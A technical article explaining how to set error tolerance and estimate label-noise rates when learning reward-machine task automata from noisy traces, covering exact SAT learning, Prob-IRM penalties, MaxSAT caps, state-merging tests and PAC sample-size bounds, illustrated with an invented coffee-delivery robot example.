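# Setting error tolerance and estimating label-noise rates when learning task automata

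## Learning a task automaton from labelled traces

A task automaton is a small finite-state machine that reads events and tracks progress through a task. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the automaton can define the whole objective. Its states record which parts of the task are done, and its transitions determine what earns reward and what counts as failure. A programmer can write the automaton by hand, but since about 2019 researchers have also built agents that learn it from recordings of their own episodes.

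Those recordings come from sensors and classifiers, which make mistakes. A learner that must explain every recording will explain some of the mistakes too, but if it is allowed to ignore a few recordings, it can ignore correct ones and drop a real part of the task, perhaps a safety rule, from the objective. The error tolerance sets how much disagreement with the data to allow. A sensible choice depends on the noise rate, which is how often errors occur.

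### Propositions, traces and outcomes

The automaton reads propositions rather than positions or camera images. Propositions are yes-or-no statements about the current step, such as "coffee picked up" or "at the office". A detector is the sensor or classifier that reports whether a proposition holds. Formal papers describe all the detectors together as one labelling function, which takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of propositions that hold.

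A trace is the sequence of these sets from one episode, stored with the episode's outcome. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three outcomes. A goal trace ends with the task complete, a dead-end trace ends in a failure the agent can't recover from, and an incomplete trace stops before either happens, for instance because the episode ran out of steps. One of their test worlds, OfficeWorld, is a 9-by-12 grid with coffee machines, an office, and fragile decorations that end the episode if the robot steps on one. A robot that finds coffee on the second recorded step and the office on the fifth produces the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, with the outcome "goal".

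### Why the task needs memory

In the task "fetch coffee, then go to the office, avoiding obstacles", a robot earns a reward for stepping into the office only if it has already picked up coffee. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action, but here the same step into the same square can earn a reward or nothing, depending on what the robot did earlier. The best action also depends on the past. In the corridor between the coffee machine and the office, the robot should head for the office if it has coffee and for the coffee machine if it doesn't.

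A reward machine supplies the missing memory. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it as a finite set of states, including an initial state, and two functions. The transition function takes the current state and the propositions that are currently true, and returns the next state. The reward function gives the reward for that step. Versions for tasks with a definite end add a goal state and a dead-end state, and the machine cannot leave either one.

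The coffee automaton of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, with decorations as the obstacles, has four states: start, carrying, goal and dead end. A coffee reading moves the automaton from start to carrying, or straight to goal if the office reading comes on the same step, since pickup and delivery then happen on one square. From carrying, an office reading leads to goal. Breaking a decoration leads from either start or carrying to dead end. When no edge applies, the automaton stays in its current state. Some edges also list propositions that must be absent, so that no reading can satisfy edges to two different states. On the five-step trace above, the automaton passes through start, start, carrying, carrying, carrying and goal.

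The agent then chooses its actions based on both the state of the environment and the state of the automaton. The reward depends only on the current pair of states, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine needs only one state if the reward ignores the past, and that no reward machine can represent a reward that depends on counting visits without limit. The number of states therefore measures how much of the past the task takes into account. A spurious or missing state changes the task that the agent is learning.

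### Exact learning

An automaton is valid for a trace if it ends in the goal state for a goal trace, in the dead-end state for a dead-end trace, and in neither state for an incomplete trace. Exact learning looks for the automaton with the fewest states that is valid for every collected trace.

Without the requirement to use the fewest states, the problem would be trivial, because a large enough automaton can give each trace its own branch. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about formulas of temporal logic, another language for tasks that unfold over time. If no trace has two different labels, a formula with zero errors always exists, but its size grows with the square of the number of traces and it is useless as a description. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran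 and colleagues, 2019) treats the preference for few states as an Occam's razor, and its proof that the agent ends up with an optimal policy relies on that preference.

Finding the smallest automaton is hard. Xu and colleagues point out that deciding whether a machine with at most *k* states can fit the data is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. For *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some *k*-state machine fits the data. They pass each formula to a SAT solver, which searches for a solution, and stop when it finds one. That solution gives the machine's transitions. Their machines must reproduce the reward at every step, whereas Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compare only the outcome. Xu and colleagues concede that their method does not scale to large problems and that faster heuristics are often needed. *Active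 Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the SAT formulation so that the solver finds the labelling function along with the transitions.

Learning the automaton and learning to act usually go on together. The agent acts under its current automaton until a trace contradicts it. ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, checks at every step for three kinds of contradiction:

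- The agent has reached the goal, and the automaton is not in its goal state.
- The agent has hit a dead end, and the automaton is not in its dead-end state.
- The episode is still running, and the automaton is already in one of those two states.

Any of these counterexamples adds its trace to the collection and triggers a new search, which allows one more state whenever no automaton with the current number fits the traces. The loop must end if the true automaton is among the candidates, because there are finitely many of them and each new automaton must fit all the earlier counterexamples, so a rejected one is never chosen again. Relearning slows the agent's training, though. In one of the two versions of ISA, the agent loses all the action values it has learned whenever it gets a new automaton.

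An exact learner also leaves out anything the traces do not require. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a grid where the robot cannot reach the office without first passing the coffee. No trace shows an office visit without coffee, so the smallest valid automaton leaves the coffee out of the task.

### What one false detection does

Suppose that in one episode the robot picks up coffee and walks into the office, giving the trace {coffee}, {office}, goal. In another, it picks up nothing, but the coffee detector fires by mistake in the corridor. The robot then walks into the office and time runs out, giving the trace {coffee}, {office}, incomplete. No automaton of any size can fit both traces, because an automaton given the same readings always finishes in the same state, and that state would have to be the goal state for one trace and some other state for the other.

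If a blank step instead separates the false coffee reading from the office, the faulty record is {coffee}, {}, {office}. A valid automaton then exists, but only if a blank step after the pickup cancels the coffee. Fitting such errors can also require extra states that correspond to nothing in the task. If the learner deletes blank steps from its traces, a common way to speed up the search, no valid automaton exists because the two records are identical again.

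*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure on a ten-square office floor. The robot brings coffee to the office without touching an obstacle and receives its reward of 1. But its detectors have reported an obstacle on the coffee square, so the correct reward machine moves to its failure state and stays there, even though the robot was rewarded. The detectors also register three squares as the office when only one is. With these readings, no reward machine over these propositions can reproduce the rewards.

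Before reward machines were introduced, Angluin and Laird (1988) observed in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a procedure that keeps only rules consistent with every example can be left with none after a single wrong example. Noise also affects the relearning of automata. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, argue that with noisy detectors an apparent counterexample is no longer a reliable signal, because the trace itself may be wrong, and that an automaton made to fit every trace will overfit to the sensor errors.

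### Three places where errors enter

The errors discussed so far have all been event errors, in which a detector reports a proposition that does not hold or misses one that does. In an outcome error, the events in the trace are correct, but a failure is recorded as a success or the reverse. Gaglione and colleagues allow for wrong classifications by accepting a formula that misclassifies up to a chosen fraction of the traces. They report that exact methods tend to fail on noisy samples or return needlessly complex formulas.

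Reward values can vary as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task in which the price of ore fluctuates, so the same sequence of events might earn a reward of 1 one time and 0.95 another. A learner that must reproduce each number exactly finds either no machine or a very large one. The paper's method instead lets an observed reward differ from the machine's average by up to a known bound.

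A disagreement between automaton and trace does not reveal which of these errors caused it. The record {coffee}, {office}, incomplete could come from a false coffee reading or from a real delivery that nobody logged. Every method resolves this ambiguity by making an assumption. In their method Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues treat the outcomes as certain and the events as noisy. They consider this reasonable when a supervisor, such as a person, can judge whether the task is done.

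Classical learning theory usually assumes the reverse. In Angluin and Laird's model, examples arrive intact and only their classification, positive or negative, flips at random with a fixed probability below one half. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) describes this as a common setting for machine learning experiments too. Angluin and Laird noted that if noise can change the bits of the example itself, one example may turn into another, and the learner then sees a different distribution from the true one. Faulty detectors alter traces in this way.

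Results for noise in the examples are less encouraging. Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, studied examples whose bits flip at random while their classifications stay correct. Simple conjunctions remain learnable if every bit flips with the same probability, at any rate below one half. When each bit has its own rate, no algorithm can tolerate more than a very small amount of noise. Real detectors differ in quality, so their noise is more like the second case, although the theorem is about fixed rows of bits and applies to event sequences only by analogy.

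### A running example

In this invented example, a delivery robot must fetch coffee and take it to the office while avoiding obstacles. It records 1,000 traces of about 20 steps each, of which 600 are goal, 200 dead end and 200 incomplete. Of the 200 dead ends, 190 are collisions with obstacles. In the other 10, an alarm sounded after the robot picked up the coffee, and the robot delivered it during the alarm, which counts as failure.

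The alarm detector fires once, on the step when the alarm starts, and the alarm then lasts until the end of the episode. It sounds in no other episode. In some of the incomplete traces, the robot passes through the office before picking anything up, which is the evidence that the coffee matters. The reward is 1 for a goal, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise, as in the work of Parac and colleagues. Once the alarm starts, the robot should therefore hold on to the coffee and let the episode run out.

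The automaton with the alarm branch has five states.

| Current state | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | coffee | Carrying |
| Start | obstacle | Dead end |
| Carrying | office | Goal |
| Carrying | obstacle | Dead end |
| Carrying | alarm | Carrying under alarm |
| Carrying under alarm | office | Dead end |
| Carrying under alarm | obstacle | Dead end |

All other readings leave the state unchanged. The fifth state is needed because the episode is still running and has not failed between the alarm and the delivery. The ten alarm traces alone do not establish this, since an automaton that moved to the dead end as soon as the alarm sounded would also reject all ten. ISA detects that premature move with its step-by-step check. Prob-IRM gets the same information by adding the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces to its data as incomplete examples.

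The smaller automaton has four states. It lacks "carrying under alarm" and the three edges that touch it, so an alarm reading changes nothing and the office always leads from carrying to goal. It is valid for 990 of the 1,000 traces. The other ten are the alarm deliveries, for which it gives a reward of 1 instead of the true −1.

If the detectors are perfect, an exact learner must return the five-state automaton, however rare the alarm is. Parac and colleagues consider it an advantage of exact methods that infrequent but valid traces always count. If the detectors can err, the ten unexplained dead ends could also come from missed collisions. An obstacle detector that missed one collision in twenty would also leave 190 dead ends with a visible obstacle and ten without.

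## What a noise rate measures and what a tolerance permits

A noise rate measures how often the detectors are wrong. If an obstacle detector misses one collision in twenty, its miss rate is 5%, and anyone who knows which collisions really happened can check that figure. A tolerance is a setting that limits how much of the data the learned automaton may contradict, so it can be a good or bad choice but not true or false.

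The noise rate and the tolerance are usually both written as percentages, but setting them equal doesn't ensure that the learner misclassifies only the noisy traces. In the running example, suppose the detectors are perfect and the learner looks for the automaton with the fewest states and edges that misclassifies at most 1% of the 1,000 traces. It returns an automaton that omits the alarm and misclassifies only the ten alarm deliveries. Suppose instead that false obstacle reports have spoiled ten of the goal traces. Any automaton that treats obstacles correctly misclassifies those ten, which is already 1%. Omitting the alarm would raise the total to twenty, so the learner has to include it. With the same tolerance, the learner drops a safety rule when the noise rate is zero and keeps it when 1% of the traces are wrong. It misclassifies whichever traces would take the most extra states and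 edges to explain, whether or not they contain errors.

### From errors per step to errors per trace

Event errors are either false reports or misses, and each kind has its own rate. Specificity is the probability that a detector does not fire when its proposition does not hold, so the false-report rate is one minus the specificity, measured per proposition and per step. Sensitivity is the probability that the detector fires when the proposition does hold, so the miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, measured per real occurrence. The outcome-error rate is the share of traces with an outcome error.

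A cap on misclassified traces is a share of traces too, so comparing it with a false-report rate takes a conversion. If a detector has specificity *s* and its errors on different steps are independent, the probability of at least one false report in *n* steps is 1 − *s*ⁿ. For a specificity of 0.99, and a proposition that never really holds, this gives:

| Steps in the trace | Average number of false reports | Traces with at least one |
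|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 500 | 5 | over 99% |

These figures are for one proposition. The running example has four, so a 20-step trace has 80 chances for a false report, and about 55% of traces would contain at least one. To keep 99% of traces free of false reports, a detector for a single proposition needs a specificity of 0.9995 if the traces have 20 steps and 0.99998 if they have 500. Long episodes are normal in this field. The OfficeWorld tests of Prob-IRM allow 500 steps, and 1,000 for the hardest task.

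Published noise levels need the same care. Parac and colleagues state theirs as "sensor confidence", the probability that a proposition holds when the detector has reported it. At 80% confidence, one in five reports is false, but errors can occur on far fewer than one in five steps. Coffee machines occupy only 2 of the 108 squares in their example grid, so a false report is possible on most steps. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, a detector with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be about 0.995 to reach 80% confidence. It then falsely reports a coffee machine on roughly one step in 200.

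The conversion also assumes that errors are independent. A detector that always misfires on one square concentrates its false reports in the traces that cross that square, and the formula then overstates how many traces are affected. Prob-IRM makes a similar assumption when it tracks the automaton's state. In an example from the paper, the robot stands still for three steps and gets the same coffee report each time. The computed probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the repeated reports add no new information. Parac and colleagues say this had little practical effect in their experiments.

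Small errors per step can add up even when the automaton is correct. In one test on the coffee task with all three relevant detectors noisy, Parac and colleagues found that an agent with a correct, handcrafted automaton did worse than one that learned its own. At every step there was some chance of false coffee and office reports occurring together, which would take the handcrafted automaton straight to its goal state. This probability accumulated over a long episode and could end it early. With the learned automaton, it accumulated more slowly.

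### Errors that change the automaton's path

Many false reports do no harm, because a reading changes the automaton's state only if the current state has an edge for it. In one goal trace from the running example, the robot picks up the coffee on step 8 and delivers it on step 20, with an assumed specificity of 0.99 for every detector.

- A false coffee report after the pickup changes nothing. Before the pickup it moves the automaton to "carrying" too early, which matters only if the robot then crosses the office without coffee. In this trace it doesn't, so false coffee reports never contradict the outcome.
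- A false obstacle report on any of the first 19 steps sends the automaton to its dead end, although the robot goes on to succeed. This happens in about 17% of such traces.
- A false alarm matters only on the 11 steps between pickup and delivery, when it makes the automaton treat the delivery as a failure. This happens in about 10% of such traces.

The three detectors are equally good, yet their errors make 0%, 17% and 10% of these traces disagree with the automaton. The 10% also depends on which automaton the learner is considering, because a false alarm can't contradict the four-state automaton, which has no alarm edge. A cap limits the share of traces that disagree with an automaton, and measuring the detectors alone can't give that share.

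The share also depends on how closely the learner checks each trace. Suppose a false office report while the robot is carrying coffee moves the automaton to its goal state too soon. If the episode ends in success, the trace still fits the automaton when the learner compares only final outcomes. ISA, the exact learner described earlier, checks each step and treats the same trace as a counterexample.

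### A cap on misclassified traces

The simplest tolerance is a maximum share of traces that the learned model may get wrong. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data*, call this share κ. Their method learns formulas of temporal logic, but the same cap could apply to an automaton. For a sample *S* and a formula φ, they require

loss(*S*, φ) = (number of traces in *S* that φ misclassifies) / (number of traces in *S*) ≤ κ

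and look for the smallest formula that meets the condition.

An ordinary SAT solver must satisfy every constraint, so the method uses a MaxSAT solver, which accepts both hard and soft constraints. The hard constraints ensure that the solution is a well-formed formula and that it is evaluated correctly on each trace. Each soft constraint is satisfied if the formula classifies a particular trace correctly, and it has a weight, normally one divided by the number of traces. The solver satisfies all the hard constraints and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft constraints. The method tries formulas of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first size where this total reaches 1 − κ.

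The method returns the smallest formula with a loss of at most κ, choosing the most accurate if there are several of that size. It never moves to a larger formula to reduce the loss further. With κ = 0.05 and 1,000 traces, it would choose a formula that misclassifies 50 traces over a slightly larger one that misclassifies none.

### Penalties traded against length

Prob-IRM sets no limit on how many examples may go unexplained, and instead gives each one a price. The learner minimises

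score = length of the automaton + sum of the penalties of the unexplained examples

where the length is the size of the logical rules that describe the automaton. An example with an infinite penalty must be explained. With finite penalties, a state or an edge stays in the automaton only if it explains examples that are worth more than it adds to the length.

The penalty budget is the total of all the penalties. Parac and colleagues show how much it matters with a small task in which the agent succeeds by visiting either place A or place B. The budget is 10 and each edge has length 6. An automaton that accepts both places scores 12. One that accepts only the more common place scores 6 plus the penalty for the other place, which is at most 5, so it scores at most 11. The correct automaton therefore never has the best (lowest) score, however many traces the agent collects.

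More data doesn't help because the budget is fixed. Each new trace takes weight away from the old ones, so a penalty measures a share of the evidence rather than an amount. With a budget of 10, an edge of length 6 is worth having only if it explains more than 60% of the total weight. With a budget of 3,200, the threshold is about 0.2%.

In this task the learner can even switch between the two wrong automata forever. Parac and colleagues built this example to show that Prob-IRM lacks ISA's guarantee of settling on the right automaton. They consider endless switching unlikely in practice because the number of traces needed for each switch grows exponentially. The hundredth switch comes only after more than two billion traces.

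### The significance level of a merging test

State-merging methods start with a tree in which every distinct beginning of a trace has its own state, and then merge states that seem equivalent. In *FlexFringe*, Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022) describe the resulting states as clusters of beginnings with similar continuations. When a merge leaves a state with two edges for the same reading, the method must also merge the states those edges lead to, and so on down the tree.

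RPNI, a standard method for traces with positive and negative labels, has no tolerance. As Soubki and Heinz (2023), in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, explain, it refuses a merge if any accepting state would join a rejecting one. A single trace with the wrong label can therefore keep two equivalent states apart. ALERGIA, the method of Carrasco and Oncina (1999), in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, compares frequencies instead. Suppose the data visit two states *n*₁ and *n*₂ times, and a given reading follows on *f*₁ and *f*₂ of those visits. The method treats the states as different if

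|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The tolerance is the significance level α. With a smaller α, the method needs a larger difference to keep two states apart, so it merges more states and produces a smaller automaton.

At α = 0.05, two states with 1,000 visits each count as different if their frequencies are more than about 9 percentage points apart. For states with 600 and 10 visits, the difference has to exceed 48 points. The alarm in the running example passes that test if the outcome is treated as the last reading of the trace. All 600 traces that go from coffee to the office end in success, and all ten that have the alarm in between end in failure. The difference is 100 points, so the method would merge the states only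 if α were below about 3 in 10 million. A conventional significance level therefore keeps the alarm that a 1% cap removes, because ten failures in ten traces are strong evidence of a difference even though they are a small share of the data.

Sebban and Janodet (2003), in *On State Merging in Grammatical Inference*, bring a statistical test to RPNI itself. Their version, RPNI*, relaxes the ban on mixing labels by comparing proportions. The textbook form of such a test divides the difference between two proportions by its standard error,

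*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *p* is the proportion in the two samples together. A one-sided test at the 5% level treats the increase as real if *z* is above 1.64. With a rule of this kind, a few conflicting labels need not block a merge.

More merging is not always the right response to noise, though. Habrard et al. (2003), in *Improvement of the State Merging Rule on Noisy Data*, replaced ALERGIA's test with a stricter one and found that the larger automata it produced performed better on noisy data, a result they call paradoxical. They evaluated the automata on sequence prediction and closeness to the true distribution, so their finding doesn't rule out that some of the additional states encoded errors.

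Tolerance can also apply to reward values. For example, Corazza and colleagues bound how far a reward may lie from the machine's average. The table lists the noise rates alongside the settings covered so far.

| Quantity | What it describes | Unit | To tolerate more |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-report rate | detector | probability per proposition per step | – |
| Miss rate | detector | probability per real occurrence | – |
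| Outcome error rate | stored outcomes | share of traces | – |
| Cap κ | learner | share of traces | raise it |
| Penalty budget | learner | units of automaton length | lower it |
| Significance level α | learner | probability per comparison | lower it |

### How Prob-IRM turns noisy readings into penalties

Prob-IRM is the most complete example of a learner that takes a noise rate as input and has separate settings for tolerance. It first uses Bayes' rule to convert each detector reading into a probability that the proposition holds. In the paper's example, the coffee and office detectors both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. A coffee report means a 65% chance that the robot is at a coffee machine. An office report means only a 48% chance that it is at the office, because there is only one office square.

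A simpler method is to accept every report whose probability is above a cut-off. Parac and colleagues tried this on the coffee task with sensors at 80% confidence. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every report and left nothing to learn from.

Prob-IRM instead samples whether each proposition holds at each step of a trace, using the probability for that proposition. It samples each probabilistic trace ten times to produce ten ordinary traces. It then deletes the blank steps and collapses runs of identical readings.

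Most of these samples can be wrong even if the detectors made no mistake. If a delivery has one correct coffee report and one correct office report, a sample keeps both with probability 0.65 × 0.48, or about 0.31, at the probabilities above. Of the ten samples, about three will read {coffee}, {office}, about three will contain only the coffee, and the rest will contain only the office or nothing at all. All ten keep the outcome "goal". The learner also receives the beginning of the delivery, {coffee}, as an incomplete example, which contradicts the samples where {coffee} alone is labeled "goal". No automaton can explain all of these examples, so the unexplained share does not estimate how often the detectors are wrong.

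The next step merges duplicates. Prob-IRM keeps one copy of each distinct sample and multiplies its penalty by the number of copies, so that likely readings of a trace count for more than unlikely ones. The full formula is

penalty = class weight × (copies from recorded traces + 0.25 × copies from the current automaton)

The class weight makes up for differences in how common the three outcomes are. The copies in the last term are artificial traces that Prob-IRM generates from the current automaton. A trained agent repeats a few good routes, so its recordings alone might no longer contain evidence for the rest of the task.

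Prob-IRM adjusts the penalties so that they add up to a budget of 3,200, and it discards any example with a penalty below 2. In the first version of the method, finite penalties are whole numbers (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*). If the budget is low, many small penalties round to zero and those examples stop counting.

The minimum penalty determines how many copies a distinct sample needs to survive. Ignoring the artificial traces, suppose the class weights in the running example divide the budget equally among the three outcomes. The 200 dead-end traces produce 2,000 samples that share about 1,067 units of penalty, or 0.53 each, so a distinct dead-end sample needs about four copies. A distinct goal sample needs about twelve, because 6,000 goal samples share the same amount.

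The ten alarm deliveries produce 100 samples, worth a total of about 53 units. When Parac and colleagues varied the budget, they measured an automaton's length by counting 2 for each edge and 1 for each condition on it. By that measure, the alarm branch would add roughly ten to the length, less than the samples are worth, so it would be worth including. But the samples count only if at least four of them are identical. If they all differ, Prob-IRM discards them before it compares any automata, whatever the budget.

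The remaining examples go to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from weighted examples and returns the automaton with the lowest score. The automaton can have up to ten states, with at most one edge from any state to another. Adding states one at a time, as the exact learners do, would stop the search too early, because ILASP can always return an automaton that is too small and add penalties to its score for the examples it leaves unexplained.

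One more tolerance determines when Prob-IRM looks for a new automaton. While the agent acts, Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each state the automaton might be in. At the end of an episode, it calculates the cross-entropy, which is

error = −ln(probability given to the outcome that really occurred)

Prob-IRM searches for a new automaton when the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6. An automaton that gave the true outcome a probability of 55% every time would have an average error of about 0.6. Confident mistakes raise the average much more. An episode whose true outcome was given a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total, so one such episode in seven is enough to trigger a new search. At one in a hundred, the rate at which the alarm deliveries occur, such episodes raise the average by only about 0.05.

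Two further rules limit needless changes. A minimum number of episodes must pass between searches, and a new automaton replaces the old one only if it has a better score. Parac and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 2 on a task with both coffee and mail and found that the choice made little difference, which they attribute to the comparison of scores.

### Longer tasks at the same noise level

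False reports become more common as episodes get longer, and misses become more common as the task requires more events. Parac and colleagues tested the effect of task length by having agents visit a growing number of locations in a fixed order, with sensors at 80% confidence. Agents did well with up to three locations, worse with four, and much worse with five.

The chance of an error-free goal trace shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. The sampling step has the same effect. If each location's report has an 80% chance of being real, a sample has a 51% chance (0.8³) of keeping all the correct reports for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five.

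Unlike these percentages, the agents' performance did not fall gradually. One likely reason is that, under the scoring rule, part of an automaton drops out entirely once the examples that support it are worth less than its length, so a small loss of clean samples can remove a whole stage of the task. Computing time may also contribute. In the main experiments on the four-location task, ILASP took up an average of 27% of the training time at 80% confidence, compared with 2% at 90%. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations.

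The settings may also have suited short tasks better than long ones. Parac and colleagues chose the budget and the relearning threshold using the coffee task, which needs only two events, and used them in every other experiment. A tolerance that works for one task can therefore be wrong for a longer one, even with the same detectors.

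## Noise rates assumed in advance

A tolerance is easiest to choose when the noise level is known in advance. In classical learning theory, the learner uses an assumed upper bound on how often an outcome is wrong to decide how many traces to collect. In work on stochastic reward machines, it uses an assumed limit on how far a reward can stray from its average to decide which disagreements to ignore. If the assumed bound is too high, the classical learner only collects more data than it needs, but the reward-machine learner can fail to learn part of the task.

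### Choosing the automaton with the fewest disagreements

Angluin and Laird's model of random classification noise flips each example's label independently with probability η, the noise rate. For task automata, an example is a trace and its label is whether it reached the goal, so dead-end and incomplete traces are both negative. η is then the outcome-error rate. It has to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information, and above it they fit the opposite rule better than the true one.

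The learner can't insist on fitting every label, so it picks the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest. To see why this works, take an automaton that is wrong about a fraction *d* of traces. It disagrees with a recorded outcome if it is wrong and the record is right, which has probability *d*(1 − η), or if it is right and the record is wrong, which has probability (1 − *d*)η. Adding these gives

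disagreement rate = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

The true automaton disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η, and any automaton that makes errors disagrees more often, by an amount proportional to its error rate. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random noise therefore leaves the expected ranking of the hypotheses unchanged. The rule does not use η.

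Suppose 5% of the outcomes in the running example are wrong. The five-state automaton and the four-state one without the alarm give different answers only on the ten alarm deliveries, so the other 990 traces don't affect which has fewer disagreements. The four-state automaton has fewer only if at least six of the ten outcomes are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. Even at an error rate of 25%, the probability is only 2%.

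### How many traces are enough

A real learner compares far more than two automata, and with a small sample some of the wrong ones will fit well by luck. Angluin and Laird calculated how many examples rule this out. Let *N* be the number of hypotheses, ε the error that the learner must stay below, δ the acceptable probability of failure, and η_b an upper bound on η that is itself below one half. It is enough to have

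*m* ≥ 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

examples. The proof starts from the disagreement formula. A hypothesis with error ε or more has an expected disagreement rate at least ε(1 − 2η) above that of the true one. If every observed rate is within half that gap of its expected value, no such hypothesis can come out ahead. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of examples that achieves this for one hypothesis, and sharing δ among all *N* of them produces the logarithm. Since η is unknown, the formula uses η_b, and a higher value only increases *m*.

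To apply this to automata, count the candidates. With *n* states and *k* possible readings there are *nk* transitions, each leading to one of *n* states, and each state either counts as the goal or doesn't. That gives at most *n*^(*nk*) × 2^*n* automata, including smaller ones, which simply leave some states unused. Four propositions make 16 possible readings. For *n* = 5, *N* is then about 10⁵⁷, but ln *N* is only about 132. With δ = 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

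| Bound on the outcome-error rate | Traces for ε = 10% | Traces for ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, exact fit | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 5% | 34,000 | 3.4 million |
| 25% | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 45% | 2.7 million | 270 million |

The first row uses the noise-free bound, ln(*N*/δ)/ε. Learning the alarm requires the figures in the last column, because ignoring it produces an error of exactly 1%. Allowing ten states instead of five would multiply the figures for noisy labels by about 2.8.

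These sample sizes are sufficient for any distribution of traces, and much smaller samples may be enough. Angluin and Laird report that Laird later found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives the same scaling for random noise. Still, the 1,000 traces in the running example are too few for the formula above to guarantee that the learner keeps the alarm.

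If η_b is too low, the learner stops collecting traces too early. Suppose it aims for ε = 10% and assumes a noise rate of 5% when the true rate is 25%. The 34,000 traces it collects then guarantee only that the error is below 18%.

### Using the noise rate as a cap

A learner that knows η needs a cap on misclassified traces, κ, that is higher than η, because random variation pushes the true automaton's misclassification rate above η about half the time. On a large sample, the disagreement formula implies that a cap of κ admits any automaton with an error up to (κ − η)/(1 − 2η).

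With 5% outcome errors, the automaton that ignores the alarm has an expected disagreement rate of 5.9%, so the cap must lie between 5% and 5.9%. But 1,000 traces are too few for such a cap to separate the two automata reliably. A cap at the midpoint, 5.45%, rejects the correct automaton about one time in four and accepts the one without the alarm about as often. Their expected disagreements differ by only nine, while the number of wrong outcomes in a sample has a standard deviation of about seven. Comparing the two automata directly on the same sample avoids this problem, because wrong outcomes on the 990 traces where they agree add equally to both counts.

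The fewest-disagreements rule needs a limit on the number of states instead. Without one, it would always select an automaton large enough to reproduce the errors. The MaxSAT method described earlier searches this way among formulas of one size.

### Finding a bound when none is known

Angluin and Laird also show how to obtain η_b from the data, assuming only that η is below one half. The true hypothesis disagrees with the labels at rate η, and no other hypothesis has a lower expected rate, so the lowest observed disagreement rate estimates η. But η_b must lie between η and one half, and the learner doesn't know how narrow that gap is.

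Their procedure tries guesses of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. In round *r* it draws a fresh sample and finds the lowest disagreement rate among all the hypotheses. It accepts the current guess if that rate is below the guess by more than 2^−(*r*+2), and otherwise moves to the next round with a larger sample. Diochnos gives the sample size for round *r* as 2^(2*r*+3) × ln(2^(*r*+1)*N*/δ).

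For the five-state automata above, the first round takes about 4,400 traces. If η is 5%, the lowest rate will almost certainly be under the threshold of 12.5%, and the procedure returns 25%. This loose bound raises the required sample at ε = 10% from 34,000 traces to 110,000. Diochnos proves that, when the procedure succeeds, η_b is at least a quarter as far from one half as η is. Not knowing the rate therefore multiplies the main sample by at most 16.

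The estimate depends on the set of candidates. If none of them can represent the alarm rule, the lowest expected disagreement rate is 5.9% instead of 5%, because disagreements caused by the missing rule count as noise. The higher estimate is still safe to use for η_b, which only has to be high enough, but a low disagreement rate can't show that the automaton is complete.

### Errors concentrated in one kind of trace

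An average error rate below one half does not guarantee that the learner will find the true rule. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, *a* and *b*, which make up 10% and 90% of the data and are both truly positive. The label of *a* is wrong 60% of the time and that of *b* 48% of the time, so on average 49.2% of labels are wrong, and the true rule disagrees with that share. A rule that calls only *b* positive disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner will settle on this wrong rule however much data it has.

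The same thing can happen to the alarm at a much lower average rate. Suppose whoever records the outcomes tends to overlook alarms and logs six of the ten alarm deliveries as successes, but makes no other mistakes. The outcome-error rate is only 0.6%, but the five-state automaton disagrees with six records and the four-state automaton with four.

The bound η_b therefore has to hold for each kind of trace separately. If it does, the noise rates may differ, because each trace that an automaton gets wrong still adds at least 1 − 2η_b to its expected disagreements. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) makes this extension for positive and negative labels with different error rates.

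Event errors can break the condition even if every outcome is correct. Suppose the alarm detector has a specificity of 0.99, the other detectors are perfect, and all 600 successful deliveries have the 11-step gap between pickup and delivery used earlier. About 60 of them will contain a false alarm in that gap. With the ten real alarm deliveries, about 70 traces will have a reported alarm, and about 86% of those will end in success. The automaton with the fewest disagreements ignores the alarm, and more data in the same proportions won't change that. The false alarms have the same effect here as an outcome-error rate of 86% on alarm deliveries.

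### Enough data, but a hard search

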